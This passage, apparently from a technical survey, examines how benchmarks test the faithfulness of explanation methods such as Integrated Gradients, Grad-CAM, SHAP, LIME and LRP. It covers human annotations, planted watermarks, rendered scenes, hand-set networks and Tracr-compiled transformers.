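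On four of the datasets, Zhang and colleagues compared several methods, including Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients between a blank image and the real one, and Grad-CAM, which works from the activity of a late layer of the network. Integrated Gradients overlapped more with the reference on all four. On photographs of men and women, its IoU was 0.34 and Grad-CAM's was 0.13. But Grad-CAM did better on all four datasets in an insertion test, which adds the highest-ranked pixels to a blank image and measures how quickly the model's confidence rises. On the same photographs, Grad-CAM scored 0.70 and Integrated Gradients scored 0.36. The two tests of faithfulness also disagreed with each other on two datasets, where a deletion test favoured Integrated Gradients.

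*GTX* (Ji, Xue and colleagues, 2023) is a third resource, built on real-world data in which only a small share of the features explain the label. It includes photographs of defective factory products, questions about Wikipedia articles, and sensor readings from three test plants (one power, two water) during staged attacks. The reference explanations for the plants come from logs of which equipment was attacked and when, so they don't depend on anyone's opinion about what matters. Common methods missed most of the marked features in these tests. On the factory photographs, the plain gradient missed 79% of the defective pixels and Integrated Gradients missed 85%. On the Wikipedia questions, both missed nearly all of the marked words. SHAP missed only 48% of the attacked sensors in the power plant, but it also flagged 53% of the others, which is no better than guessing.

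These figures may make the methods look worse than they are. The paper reports an F1 of 0.81 for the Wikipedia questions, but by its own formula a method that finds none of the marked words scores 0. Ji and colleagues also used F1 to choose the score above which a feature counted as important. If the same miscalculation affected that choice, the threshold was probably too strict. They trained the models for only five passes through the data and did not prioritize tuning. If a model never learned to use the attacked sensors, a faithful explanation of it would not point to them.

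### When the model takes a shortcut

Because the e-SNLI data contain a shortcut, scoring explanations against human marks can penalise a correct one. Camburu and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which a model labelled 67% of premise-hypothesis pairs correctly after reading only the hypothesis. It could do this because some words predict the label. For instance, "sleeping" and "nobody" appear mostly in contradictions.

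Suppose the premise is "A man plays guitar" and the hypothesis is "A man is sleeping". For contradictions, e-SNLI's workers had to highlight at least one word in each sentence, so the reference might be "plays" and "sleeping". If the hypothesis-only model relied on "sleeping", a method that correctly returns only that word has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.5, which gives an F1 of 0.67. A method that returns both words gets an F1 of 1, so the benchmark ranks it higher, even though its explanation is false because the model never received the word "plays".

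Models that read the whole input can also succeed without the evidence people would cite. ERASER includes models in which one part selects words and another predicts from those words alone, so researchers know which words the second part used. One such model, trained without human marks, scored 0.92 out of 1 at classifying film reviews. Its selections almost never matched the annotators' passages, with an F1 of 0.01 when only an IoU above 0.5 counted as a match. The strict matching rule explains part of this, but the F1 was still only 0.32 when the selections were compared word by word.

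A dataset's builders may not notice a shortcut in it. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their pancreas scans with tumours came from one source and their healthy scans from another. A classifier could learn to recognise the source and ignore the tumour. A faithful map of that classifier would highlight whatever distinguishes the two sources, so it would score badly against the tumour outlines.

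Testers often try to avoid this problem by scoring only the cases that the model gets right. According to a catalogue of evaluation methods by DFKI, the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence, this assumes that a correct prediction implies the intended reason. That assumption fails whenever "sleeping" leads the hypothesis-only model to the right label. The catalogue also notes that models may find valid reasons that the annotators didn't mark. It therefore treats agreement with human annotations as a measure of plausibility, not faithfulness.

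### Marks derived from the task

In *QUACKIE*, Rychener, Renard and colleagues (2020) tried to avoid relying on annotators' opinions by choosing a task whose definition determines the correct explanation. They took existing datasets of questions about short texts and turned them into a yes-or-no task of deciding whether a text contains the answer to a question. For example, one text describes several attacks on the city of Dyrrachium, and the question is when the Normans attacked. The reference explanation is the one sentence that contains the answer, 1185. People originally located the answers, but nobody had to judge why a model would say yes. Rychener and colleagues argue that a successful model must rely on this sentence, since the text doesn't answer the question without it.

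Rychener and colleagues tested this argument on two models by removing the reference sentence. One model's probability of "yes" almost always either stayed the same or fell from 1 to 0. On Wikipedia texts it fell by 0.62 on average, so the model still answered yes in about 38% of cases, perhaps because of other sentences on the same subject. When the researchers kept only the reference sentence, the probability fell by just 0.03 on average. The sentence was therefore nearly always enough for a "yes" but often not necessary, like the bankruptcy of the loan applicant who had also missed a payment.

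QUACKIE thus removes the annotators' bias, but the task only determines which sentence a model should use, and a model can still take a shortcut. A smaller problem is that Rychener and colleagues assume a single sentence is enough to find the answer, which was true in 86.4% of cases in an earlier analysis of the source data.

The plain gradient picked out the reference sentence in 91% of cases for one model but only 75% for the other, which often still answered yes without that sentence. The gradient may have explained the second model less well, or it may have correctly pointed to other sentences that the model was using. LIME scored 70% and 58%, but the researchers had the resources for only 100 altered copies per text instead of the usual 5,000, and its scores had risen steeply between 10 and 100 copies. A stricter version of QUACKIE could keep only the cases where removing the reference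 sentence changes the answer. An experiment on the model, as well as the definition of the task, would then support each reference explanation.

### Grounded explanations of language models

In *XplainLLM*, Chen, Chen and colleagues (2023) aim to explain the model itself. Their dataset has 24,204 explanations of how two language models, Llama-3-8B and RoBERTa-large, answered multiple-choice questions about everyday situations. For each question, they retrieved related concepts from ConceptNet, a large network of common-sense knowledge. A second neural network processed these concepts, and the system chose its answer using the outputs of this network and the language model. The concepts with the highest attention weights in the second network became the "reason-elements". GPT-3.5 or GPT-4 then wrote one paragraph on why the model had chosen its answer and another on why it had rejected the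 alternatives.

In one entry, Lucy is upset that John can't express affection, and the model chooses "unfeeling" to describe how he seems to her. The top five reason-elements are "enraged", "delay", "abiogenesis" (the origin of life from non-living matter), "sneerer" and "helpable". According to the written explanation, these words seem unrelated at first but may be connected to the dialogue. For example, "sneerer" might be linked to John's apparent lack of passion. GPT-4 rated the explanation 4 out of 5 for faithfulness, meaning how accurately it reflected the model's computation.

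GPT-4 could not have known this, because its instructions included the question, the options, the prediction, the reason-elements and the explanation, but no measurements from inside the model. The human checks have the same limitation. Reviewers read every explanation and sent back those with errors, and three experts and 50 members of the public rated a sample of 20. The experts' average rating was 0.93 out of 1. For accuracy, the public gave explanations of correct answers 0.87 but explanations of wrong answers only 0.64. An explanation can be faithful even when the answer is wrong, so the raters may partly have been judging the answers.

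These checks show that people find the explanations clear and convincing, but not that "sneerer" had any effect on the choice of "unfeeling". To test that, a researcher could remove the top five concepts and see whether the answer changed more often than after removing five others at random. Even a positive result would apply only to the combined system, because the original language model might choose its answers differently without the second network. Chen and colleagues also report that other language models answered more accurately when given examples from the dataset, but an example can be useful without accurately describing another model's reasoning.

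### The case for agreement with people

Ji and colleagues defend human marks as a standard, and acknowledge that they are testing explanations of the data, not of the model. They argue that explanations that match human judgement are more useful. For example, a doctor could use one to explain a diagnosis without consulting a specialist. This argument is reasonable if the doctor only wants to know where the lesion is. But if she wants to know whether to trust the model, a map that highlights the lesion could mislead her when the model relied on something else. Rychener and colleagues endorse the view that a convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome, because it encourages unwarranted trust in the model.

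A more moderate defence, which Moshkovitz and colleagues also make, is that faithfulness alone doesn't make an explanation useful. In *Rethinking Saliency Maps*, Elisha, Cohen and colleagues (2026) want researchers to start from what users are trying to find out. For instance, a user may want to know why a model chose "dog" over a particular alternative, not just which pixels raised its score for "dog". But they propose four new measures of faithfulness for this purpose, so they still want explanations to be faithful as well as useful.

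Human marks are a better test of models than of interpretability methods. If researchers already have good evidence that a method is faithful, a disagreement between its explanations and the marks suggests that the model uses different evidence from people. For the pancreas scans, a faithful map that highlighted something other than the tumour would be a reason to reject the classifier and look for a difference between the two sources of images.

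## Truth planted in the training data

The pancreas scans contained a possible shortcut by accident, so nobody knew whether a classifier trained on them would use it. Researchers can also plant a shortcut on purpose and arrange the data so that a model can't do well without it. If the model does well, the planted feature becomes the reference explanation. Nobody has to judge what a sensible reason would look like, but researchers have to infer from the model's performance what it must have learned.

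### What a model's accuracy can prove

In *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* (2022), Zhou, Booth and colleagues describe a network that learns to detect cancer from X-rays. Some of the images come from a cancer centre that adds a timestamp in the corner, so the network could learn to use it. But even if the timestamp predicted cancer perfectly, the network could learn the medical signs instead. Zhou and colleagues therefore weaken every existing cue before adding their own.

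Suppose there are 1,000 X-rays. The first step keeps each label with probability r and flips it otherwise. If r = 0.8, about 200 labels are now wrong. A classifier that identified the medical signs perfectly would match only about 800 of the new labels, so any classifier that relies on the original images has an expected accuracy of at most 80%. The second step adds a watermark to every X-ray whose new label is "cancer", so a classifier that detects the watermark can be right every time. The third step trains a model and tests it on new images. If it scores 97%, it must be using the watermark, because nothing else in the images could have raised its accuracy above 80%.

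In general, the ceiling without the watermark is the larger of r and 1 − r. A model could still beat the ceiling by luck on a small test set. With a ceiling of 80%, the chance of getting at least 19 of 20 images right is about 7%, but the chance of getting at least 190 of 200 right is about one in a billion. Zhou and colleagues had 200 test images for each pair of classes in their experiments.

At r = 0.8, a model that scores 97% may also use the medical signs, since they still carry some information. Zhou and colleagues use Shapley values to work out how credit for the accuracy could be divided between the signs and the watermark. For a model with perfect accuracy, the watermark raises accuracy from 50% to 100% if it is added first, and from at most 80% to 100% if it is added after the medical signs. Its average contribution is therefore at least 35 points out of 50, or 70% of the credit.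 At r = 0.5, the new labels are random, so the original images don't help predict them. A model that scores above 95% then gets nearly all its accuracy from the watermark, and a correct attribution should put nearly all its weight there.

The reference also has to allow for decisions based on a missing feature. Suppose positive images have a watermark at the top and negative images have it at the bottom. A model could use only the top edge and classify an image as negative when the watermark is missing there. An attribution that highlighted the empty top edge would then be correct, so the reference region has to include both places.

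Zhou and colleagues score a map by its inside share, which is the sum of the absolute values of the attributions inside the region divided by the same sum over the whole image. If the absolute values add up to 6 inside the region and 4 outside, the inside share is 0.6.

### Saliency maps, attention and rationales

For the image tests, Zhou and colleagues collected photographs of eight bird species and trained networks to tell pairs of species apart. They set r to 0.5 and altered the photographs in one class by adding a watermark, blurring the edges, darkening the centre, or adding a stripe of shifted colour or noise. Of 100 networks, 70 exceeded 95% accuracy.

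None of the five saliency methods consistently gave the altered region an inside share close to 100%. SHAP did best, averaging 69% for regions that covered 40% of the image, where random scores would have given 40%. The methods were often better at showing that a decision was due to a watermark's presence than to its absence. SHAP's inside share also fell as the watermark became less visible, although developers most need help finding artefacts that are hard to see.

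The score is rather strict. Suppose a map of a 50,000-pixel image gives 1 to each of the 1,000 pixels in a watermark and 0.02 to all the others. Anyone looking at it would see the watermark at once, but the map's inside share is only 1,000 / (1,000 + 980), or about 0.5. A low score therefore doesn't always mean that the map would mislead a person. The methods' failure to track the networks' reliance on the planted feature is harder to excuse. As a network's accuracy rose during training, its reliance on the altered region must have risen too, but only SHAP on watermarks showed this rise consistently.

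Attention weights did worse. Zhou and colleagues gave beer reviews random labels, then changed every article ("a", "an" or "the") to "the" in positive reviews and to "a" in negative ones. The network reached 97% accuracy, which it could do only by using the articles. The articles made up 7.9% of the words and received 10.3% of the attention, averaged over 11 training runs.

In a harder version, the articles matched the label in one half of each review and were chosen at random in the other half. The table gives averages over 11 runs, with each group's share of the words in brackets.

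| Half with the decisive articles | Attention on decisive articles | Attention on useless articles |
|---|---|---|
| First | 15.9% (4.1%) | 5.9% (3.8%) |
| Second | 12.0% (3.8%) | 12.6% (4.1%) |

When the decisive articles were in the second half, the useless ones received slightly more attention. The results also varied widely between runs, so a clear pattern in one trained network may not appear in another. One likely reason for the failure is that the network mixes information from surrounding words before it calculates attention, so the weight on "hops" may partly reflect the article in front of it.

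Rationale models, the two-part kind included in ERASER, did much better. In the simpler test they selected the articles almost perfectly, except for one model that tended to pick the first few words of a review. In the harder test they still selected almost only articles, but one of the two designs often included useless articles and missed decisive ones. The predicting part receives only the selected words and may ignore some of them, so a rationale limits what the model could have used without showing exactly what it did use.

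Zhou and colleagues recommend that, before any real analysis, a developer train a model that has to use a known feature and check that the planned method highlights it.

### The blame problem

Zhou and colleagues could attribute these failures to the methods because their networks had almost nothing but the planted feature to rely on. In most planted datasets, a method may disagree with the reference explanation either because it described the model wrongly or because the model learned something other than the planted feature. Suppose a method highlights the planted feature in 60 out of 100 models. The method was wrong 40 times if all 100 models use that feature, but it may have been right every time if only those 60 do.

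An earlier dataset of dogs and birds illustrates the problem. In *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (2020), Adebayo and colleagues always put dogs on one kind of background and birds on another. Because their model was accurate when it saw only the background, they concluded that a correct attribution should highlight only the background. Zhou and colleagues trained a model on the same data and found that it was highly accurate on the background alone, on the animal alone, and on both together. A method that highlighted the dog might therefore have been right, but the benchmark would have marked it wrong.

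Even the test on backgrounds was less clear than it looked. The appendix to *Do Feature Attribution Methods Correctly Attribute Features?* points out that cutting a dog out of a photograph leaves a dog-shaped hole. A model could recognise the animal from this outline, so "background alone" still contained information about the foreground.

Making the labels independent of the animals would have prevented this, because a model could then have reached high accuracy only by using the backgrounds. But the resulting task is artificial. A network trained on coin-toss labels and watermarks doesn't have to recognise birds, so the test shows little about how well a method explains bird recognition. Other researchers have kept a realistic task and tried to make the alternatives unlikely.

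### Questions about rendered scenes

*Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (Arras, Osman and Samek, 2020) uses computer-generated scenes of three to ten simple objects on a plain grey surface. The model receives a scene and a question, such as "What material is the tiny cyan sphere?" Because software generates both the scene and the question, it can also produce the reference explanation, a mask that marks exactly the pixels belonging to the sphere. A different question about the same scene needs a different mask, so a method can't do well by always highlighting the middle of the image or the most prominent object.

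The collection has 39,761 simple questions about a single object and 100,000 complex ones that may involve several. Arras and colleagues tested methods on a network that answered 98.2% of the simple questions correctly, and they scored the methods only on its correct answers. One of their two scores, "relevance mass accuracy", is the inside share. The other, rank accuracy, is the share of the highest-scoring pixels that fall inside the mask, counting as many pixels as the mask contains. For example, if the mask has two pixels with scores of 5 and 1, and the two pixels outside it have scores of 3 and 1, the inside share is 6/10 = 0.6. The top two pixels are those with scores of 5 and 3, and only the first is inside the mask, so the rank accuracy is 0.5.

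The table gives average scores for the simple questions. Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP) passes the output score back through the network, dividing it among the units at each layer in proportion to their contributions. Guided Backpropagation computes a modified gradient by discarding negative signals on the way back.

| Method | Inside share, target object | Rank accuracy, target object | Inside share, all objects |
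|---|---|---|---|
| LRP | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.96 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.97 |
| Guided Backpropagation | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.72 |
| Gradient | 0.49 | 0.34 | 0.66 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.09 | 0.17 | 0.32 |

Integrated Gradients put almost none of its attribution on the grey surface but about a quarter on the wrong objects. Grad-CAM put two thirds of its attribution on the surface. Its maps come from a late layer with few positions and must be enlarged to fit the image, so some of this may be blur around small objects. But even for large objects, Grad-CAM's inside share was only 0.29.

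These scores are better than a user could expect, because Arras and colleagues tuned each method on the benchmark and reported its best version. Integrated Gradients scored 0.71 when its baseline was the average colour of the training images, but only 0.27 with the black image that its inventors used. A user with an ordinary model has no masks and so can't tell which baseline is better. Samek is also one of LRP's inventors, so LRP's lead would be more convincing if an independent group repeated the test.

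The ranking contradicts the 2018 experiment that randomised the internal numbers of image models, in which Guided Backpropagation failed and the gradient and Grad-CAM passed. Arras and colleagues suspect that altering a model produces artefacts, and prefer their own test because it leaves the model and the images unchanged. Another possibility is that Guided Backpropagation highlights objects whatever the model does, but its maps do depend on the question the network was asked. If it ignored the question, it would probably put no more than about a third of its 0.72 on the target, since every scene has at least three objects, but it put 0.58 there.

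A low score still doesn't prove that the method is wrong, because nothing forces the network to rely only on the pixels in the mask. Arras and colleagues argue that for a question about colour, at least, the answer can be found only on the object. The scores for colour questions were almost the same as for the others, which suggests that the network treats all the simple questions in a similar way. But the masks leave out shadows, and the network could use a shadow to identify a shape. LRP's inside share also rose from 0.85 to 0.90 when the network was almost certain of its answer. Arras and colleagues suggest that in the harder cases the network may be uncertain between several objects. If so, a faithful map would be spread across those objects and would score lower even though the method was working correctly.

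Complex questions also make it less clear what the mask should contain. One question involves finding objects the same size as a small brown sphere. The narrowest mask covers only the sphere, a wider one adds the other small objects, and the widest adds every shiny object, because the program behind the question also checks for shininess. LRP's inside share over the complex questions rose from 0.82 with the narrowest masks to 0.91 with the widest. The methods kept roughly the same order, so the choice of mask matters more for judging a method on its own than for comparing it with others.

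### Shapes hidden in noise

The plain grey surface makes the reference clearer but removes a common difficulty of real images, where the background often helps a model interpret the object. Clark, Wilming and Haufe (2023), in *XAI-TRIS*, put this difficulty back. Their images contain a T or an L made of four blocks, on a noisy background, and the reference explanation is the set of pixels that belong to the shapes. There are four problems:

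- In the linear problem, a T near the top left indicates one class and an L near the bottom right indicates the other.
- In the multiplicative problem, the shapes are in the same places but scale the background instead of adding to it.
- In the rigid problem, the shape can appear anywhere and in any of four rotations.
- In the XOR problem, both shapes are always present, each either lighter or darker than the background. The class depends on whether they match, so neither shape predicts it alone.

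In the first two problems, the reference includes both places, because the absence of the T is as informative as the presence of the L. Zhou and colleagues took the same precaution with watermarks.

Each problem has three kinds of background: independent noise, smoothed noise and photographs. Smoothing makes neighbouring pixels similar, so a pixel just outside the shape has roughly the same noise as the pixels just inside it. A model can use the outside pixel to subtract the noise, which makes that pixel a suppressor. The published accuracies suggest that the models did this. On the linear problem, a simple linear model was 89.7% accurate with independent noise and 100% accurate with smoothed noise, even though Clark and colleagues had made the shapes fainter for the smoothed noise.

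Clark and colleagues tested 16 methods on up to three kinds of model and scored only cases that the models classified correctly. Besides the inside share, they used a score based on the least work needed to move the attribution onto the reference pixels. They divided that work by the longest distance in the image and subtracted the result from 1. Suppose the reference is a single pixel in one of their 64 × 64 images, and a method puts all its attribution on a pixel 9 steps away. The longest distance is about 89, so the method scores 1 − 9/89 = 0.90, while its inside share is 0. The second score is more forgiving of near misses, but a high value doesn't show that a method found the reference pixels.

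Smoothing the noise made the explanations worse in most cases. On the rigid and XOR problems with smoothed noise, nearly every method did worse than a Laplace filter, which marks edges in an image without using the model. Clark and colleagues caution that the shapes in the rigid problem stood out unusually clearly, which helps an edge filter. Still, the comparison shows that agreement with a planted answer can be as misleading as disagreement, because the filter would give the same map for a trained model and an untrained one and so explains neither.

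How much of the methods' poor performance counts as error depends on what the explanations are meant to show. Clark and colleagues count any attribution to a suppressor as a mistake, but a reader who wants to know what the model uses would accept some of it. A model might also use only some of the pixels in a shape. The inside share allows for this, because a map with all its attribution on one corner of the T still gets 1, but the distance score doesn't fully allow for it. Different kinds of model also produced very different explanations for the same problem. Comparing them with the planted reference can't establish whether the models solved the problem in different ways or the methods worked better on some models than on others.

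Clark and colleagues later collected datasets of this kind in EXACT, a platform for comparing explanation methods. The platform makes the scores easier to reproduce but doesn't show what each trained model learned.

### Removing parts and measuring the effect

*FunnyBirds* (2023), by Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth, avoids this inference by measuring what the model uses. As Miró-Nicolau and colleagues describe it, each image shows a cartoon bird with a body, beak, eye, feet, tail and wings, and each of the 50 classes has its own combination of these parts. To find out how much the beak matters to a trained model, a tester removes it, fills in the background behind it, and records how far the model's score for the correct class falls. If that score is 0.9 for the whole bird, 0.3 without the beak and 0.9 without the tail, the reference explanation gives the beak an importance of 0.6 and the tail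 0.

A model that had learned to ignore the tail would therefore have a different reference explanation from one that relied on it. Removing parts can produce images unlike any the model was trained on, so Hesse and colleagues included birds with missing parts in the training data. Removing parts works only because they control how the images are made and so know exactly what is behind each part, which a photograph of a real bird doesn't show.

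The reference still depends on the convention of removing one part at a time. If the beak and the feet were each enough to identify a bird, both would get 0, like the missed payment and the bankruptcy. All the pixels in a part also share one value, so the reference can't show whether the model uses the beak's tip or the beak's colour.

Miró-Nicolau and colleagues extended the method to silhouettes of the birds, sequences of numbers that trace each bird's outline, and tables. They argue that because the reference comes from the model's own behaviour, it remains valid even when the model is often wrong. Their classifier for the outlines had an F1 of only 0.63, too low for an argument like Zhou and colleagues' to establish which features it used.

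One of their scores, similarity, rescales the method's map and the reference so that each adds up to 1, then adds up the smaller of the two values in each place. If the reference gives the beak 0.7 and the tail 0.3, and a method gives them 0.4 and 0.6, the similarity is 0.4 + 0.3 = 0.7. On the silhouettes, the gradient scored 0.38 and LIME scored 0.29. Another score measures how well a method distinguishes important places from random ones, with 0.5 being chance. On that score, the gradient got 0.50 and LIME got 0.93. LIME first divides the image into regions, which helped it separate the bird from the background, but it still didn't assign the right values to the bird's parts. A database that published only one of these scores would misrepresent both methods.

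In the table experiment, the model receives three features between 0 and 1. The gradient's similarity was 0.98, against 0.64 for Integrated Gradients and 0.56 for LIME. But "removing" a feature here means lowering it by one hundredth, and the effect of such a small change is almost exactly the gradient multiplied by 0.01, so the gradient was bound to do well. For the earlier model that added 2, 5, −1 and 4, this rule would give every number the same importance, making the gradient's answer of 1, 1, 1, 1 correct and the attribution 2, 5, −1, 4 wrong. The experiment fairly tests whether a method measures the effect of small changes, but it is weak evidence of which method explains tables best.

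*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* also infers what a model uses from its accuracy. Its images show one of six shapes, such as a filled circle or an empty square, on crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. All six classes use the same backgrounds, so a model that used only the background would have to guess. The trained models are about 99% accurate, so they must use the shapes. But they may not use the whole shape, since a corner is enough to distinguish a triangle from a circle. The paper scores maps by their cosine similarity to a reference that covers the whole shape, which is 1 when the two are proportional. If a shape has 100 pixels and a map highlights only 25 of them, all equally, the score is 25 / (√25 × √100) = 0.5, even if those are exactly the pixels the model uses.

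The paper uses these scores mainly to test indirect measures of explanation quality, which don't need a reference. One popular measure, Average Drop, hides whatever a map leaves dark and records how much the model's confidence falls. If a map highlights the whole image, nothing is hidden and the map gets a perfect result. Average Drop agreed least with the reference scores, both on the shapes and on FunnyBirds. A collection of planted cases can help researchers choose measures for ordinary models, where no reference exists. But if the reference wrongly penalises maps that highlight only the decisive corner, measures that also penalise them will look better than they should.

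### Cutting the connections

*Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods* (Rao, Böhle and Schiele, 2022) addresses the blame problem by controlling which inputs can reach the output. In its DiFull test, several images form a grid, and the output for each class is connected to only one cell. If the dog output is connected only to the top-left cell, the other three cells can't affect it, so any attribution to them is an error, regardless of what the network learned or how accurate it is. Unlike a network with hand-set weights, this one can be trained in the usual way, because the guarantee depends only on the missing connections.

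Some methods can fail even this test. Grad-CAM averages the gradient over all positions in a late layer, then multiplies the activity at each position by that average. Suppose the layer has two positions, with an activity of 2 in the connected cell and 4 in the disconnected one. If the output equals the activity in the connected cell, the gradients are 1 and 0, so their average is 0.5, and Grad-CAM gives the two positions 1 and 2. Two thirds of the attribution is then in a cell that can't affect the output. The plain gradient correctly gives the disconnected cell 0. An edge filter would also fail, because it marks edges in every cell.

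DiFull can prove that a method is wrong, but not that it is right. If the network recognised the dog by its ears, a method that highlighted only the grass in the top-left cell would still get a perfect score. Distinguishing the ears from the grass would require knowing how the connected part of the network computes its output.

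## Models whose mechanism is known from their construction

DiFull controls which inputs can reach the output, but training determines the rest of the network. If researchers instead set every weight themselves, they know what each unit computes and don't have to infer from the model's accuracy what it must have learned.

### Networks with hand-set weights

With suitable weights, a unit can act as a logical operator. In *Precise Benchmarking of Explainable AI Attribution Methods*, Brandt, Raatjens and Gaydadjiev (2023) built an image classifier largely from such units, limiting their outputs to between 0 and 1. A unit that adds two inputs and a bias (a constant) of −1 computes AND, because 1 + 1 − 1 = 1 but 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. With a bias of 0, it computes OR. A unit with a single input, a weight of −1 and a bias of 1 computes NOT.

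The early layers detect small patterns and combine them into larger ones, called concepts. The later layers check where the concepts appear in a 3 × 3 grid. One class requires a concept in a particular cell, another requires it in exactly one of two cells (XOR), and another requires it to be absent from four cells. To produce the reference explanation, Brandt and colleagues traced each class score back to the pixels. They passed the full influence to both inputs of an AND and divided it among the active inputs of an OR.

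Brandt and colleagues tested 14 attribution methods. Grad-CAM highlighted every copy of a concept, including copies in cells that didn't matter for the class, because it works from a layer that comes before the layers that check positions. For XOR, they argue that an explanation should show both the concept that is present and the one that has to be absent. DeconvNet, an early method that passes back only positive signals, showed both, but for the wrong reason. The network computes XOR as (A OR B) AND NOT (A AND B), and DeconvNet picked up the absent concept only through the first bracket, not the second. LIME and KernelSHAP were partly right. No method fully explained why an image belonged to a class when the reason was a missing concept.

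On an overall score from 0 to 1, Integrated Gradients got 0.94 and the gradient multiplied by the input got 0.90. Guided Backpropagation got 0.63, Grad-CAM 0.46, KernelSHAP 0.44 and LIME 0.41. The ranking partly reflects the choice of reference. For a concept that counts towards the class, the reference multiplies the traced influence by the detector's weights and the pixel values, which is close to what the two leading methods calculate. LIME and KernelSHAP did better than both of those methods on XOR, which the overall score does not show.

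*XAI-Units* (Lee, Wong and colleagues, 2025) tests one behaviour at a time, like unit tests in programming. The software package pairs small networks, whose weights are set by hand, with generated tabular data. The table below gives each method's mean squared error, where 0 is perfect. In the cancellation test, one feature can switch off another. In the interaction test, one feature changes another's weight. In the zero test, a feature has a special effect when its value is 0, as a heart rate of 0 would.

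| Method | Weighted sum | Cancellation | Interaction | Zero | AND | OR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| Gradient × input | 0.000 | 0.175 | 0.000 | 11.899 | 0.094 | 3.287 |
| Sampled Shapley values | 0.000 | 0.055 | 0.073 | 0.000 | 0.010 | 0.010 |
| LIME | 0.000 | 0.179 | 0.099 | 0.000 | 0.064 | 0.064 |
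| KernelSHAP | 0.000 | 0.470 | 0.128 | 0.000 | 0.355 | 0.352 |

Suppose a feature x has the value 2 and a weight of 1, and a switch c cancels it, so the output is 0. The reference first turns off the switch, which raises the output to 2, so c gets 0 − 2 = −2. It then removes x, which returns the output to 0, so x gets 2 − 0 = 2. The cancellation leaves the unit inactive with a gradient of zero, so gradient-based methods return 0 for both, and a user would conclude that neither x nor c mattered.

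The errors in the interaction column are harder to blame on the methods. Suppose x = 2, and its weight is 1 when c = 0 and 3 when c = 1. If c = 1, the output is 6. The reference removes x first, so it attributes all 6 to x and 0 to c. Shapley values average over both orders of removal and attribute 4 to x and 2 to c. An exact Shapley calculation would therefore fail this test even though it works as intended.

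The zero test has a different flaw. Lee and colleagues want methods to give a feature credit when its value of 0 matters, but their formula subtracts the output with the feature set to 0 from the actual output. If the feature is already 0, the difference is always 0. Most methods pass because they make the same comparison. The large error for gradient × input must come from the cases where the feature is 1.

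Unit tests can also find programming errors. In another test, some features add the same amount to the score of every class, so they can't affect the predicted probabilities. Every method except DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activity with its activity on a baseline input, gave these features almost no importance. DeepLIFT's error was 62.9. Lee and colleagues traced this to Captum, a popular software library, which applied a normalisation step at a different stage than DeepLIFT's inventors had recommended. Moving the step to the recommended stage reduced the error to 0. Someone who got the same scores for an ordinary model would have had no reason to suspect the software.

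Hand-set weights can exaggerate a method's weakness, however. When Lee and colleagues trained networks on the cancellation task, Integrated Gradients had an error of 0.060, about a third of its error on the hand-set network. They suspect that trained networks spread the cancellation over many units, so fewer gradients vanish. The comparison is not exact, because the trained networks made some errors and may not have followed the intended mechanism.

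### Compiling a program into a transformer

Most language models are transformers, which have too many weights to set by hand. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) automated the work with a compiler that translates readable code into the weights of a working transformer.

A transformer divides its input into tokens, such as words or letters, and keeps a list of numbers, called the residual stream, for each position. Each layer reads from the residual stream and adds its results to it. Attention heads move information between positions, while multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately.

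Tracr's programs are in RASP, a language that Weiss and colleagues introduced in 2021. Its instructions correspond to these two kinds of component. The following program calculates what fraction of the tokens so far are the letter x:

```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

The first line checks whether each token is x. For every position, the second selects that position and all earlier ones. The third averages `is_x` over the selected positions. The table shows the values for the input x, a, c, x.

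| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | x | a | c | x |
| `is_x` | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Selected positions | 1 | 1–2 | 1–3 | 1–4 |
| `frac_prevs` | 1 | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/2 |

To compile the program, Tracr works out how the variables depend on each other and lists the values each can take. It then translates every operation into a ready-made block of weights, places the blocks in layers in the right order, and gives each variable its own part of the residual stream. Finally, it assembles the weight matrices.

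The line that defines `is_x` becomes an MLP that acts as a lookup table, writing 1 wherever the token is x. The other two lines become one attention head. A head gives every position a score and turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, with each weight proportional to e raised to its score. Tracr gives selected positions a score of 100 and the others 0, so the others receive practically no weight. At position 3, the head gives each of the first three positions a weight of 1/3 and averages their `is_x` values of 1, 0 and 0 to get 1/3. Tracr also puts a special token at the start of the input. This kind of head gives that token a score of 50, so it attends to the token only if the program has selected nothing else.

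Attention can only average, so counting takes an extra step. To count the x's, a head attends equally to the start token, which carries the value 1, and to every x, which carries 0. If there are three x's, the average is 1/4. An MLP then calculates 1 ÷ (1/4) − 1 = 3.

The compiled model for `frac_prevs` has two attention layers and two MLP layers, but the first attention layer and the last MLP layer do nothing. Its residual stream has 14 numbers per position, of which 12 describe the input and two hold `is_x` and `frac_prevs`. The model therefore has the fullest form of reference explanation, a program with each step matched to a component.

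Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled models as a minimum bar. Each variable has its own place in a compiled model, so a method might succeed by reading off the numbers one at a time. The same method might fail on trained networks, which often store more features than they have places for, so that the features overlap (called superposition). A good method might also fail on compiled models because it relies on properties that only trained networks have.

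Lindner and colleagues tried to make the models more realistic by training them to fit their variables into a smaller residual stream. The `frac_prevs` model worked about as well with 6 numbers per position as with 14. But a compressed model that sorted numbers no longer worked exactly as its program described, even though its answers were almost always right. The outputs of its layers had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to those of the original, where 1 would be a perfect match. The original marked each token's destination by switching on one of several numbers, while the compressed model seemed to store the destination as the size of a single number.

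Thurnherr and Scheurer used language models to generate more Tracr programs as test cases and published them as TracrBench in 2024. A language model can write a program that does something other than the intended task. The compiled model follows the program as written, so the reference circuit would still be correct, but a description of the model based on the intended task would be wrong.

### Training a network to follow a program

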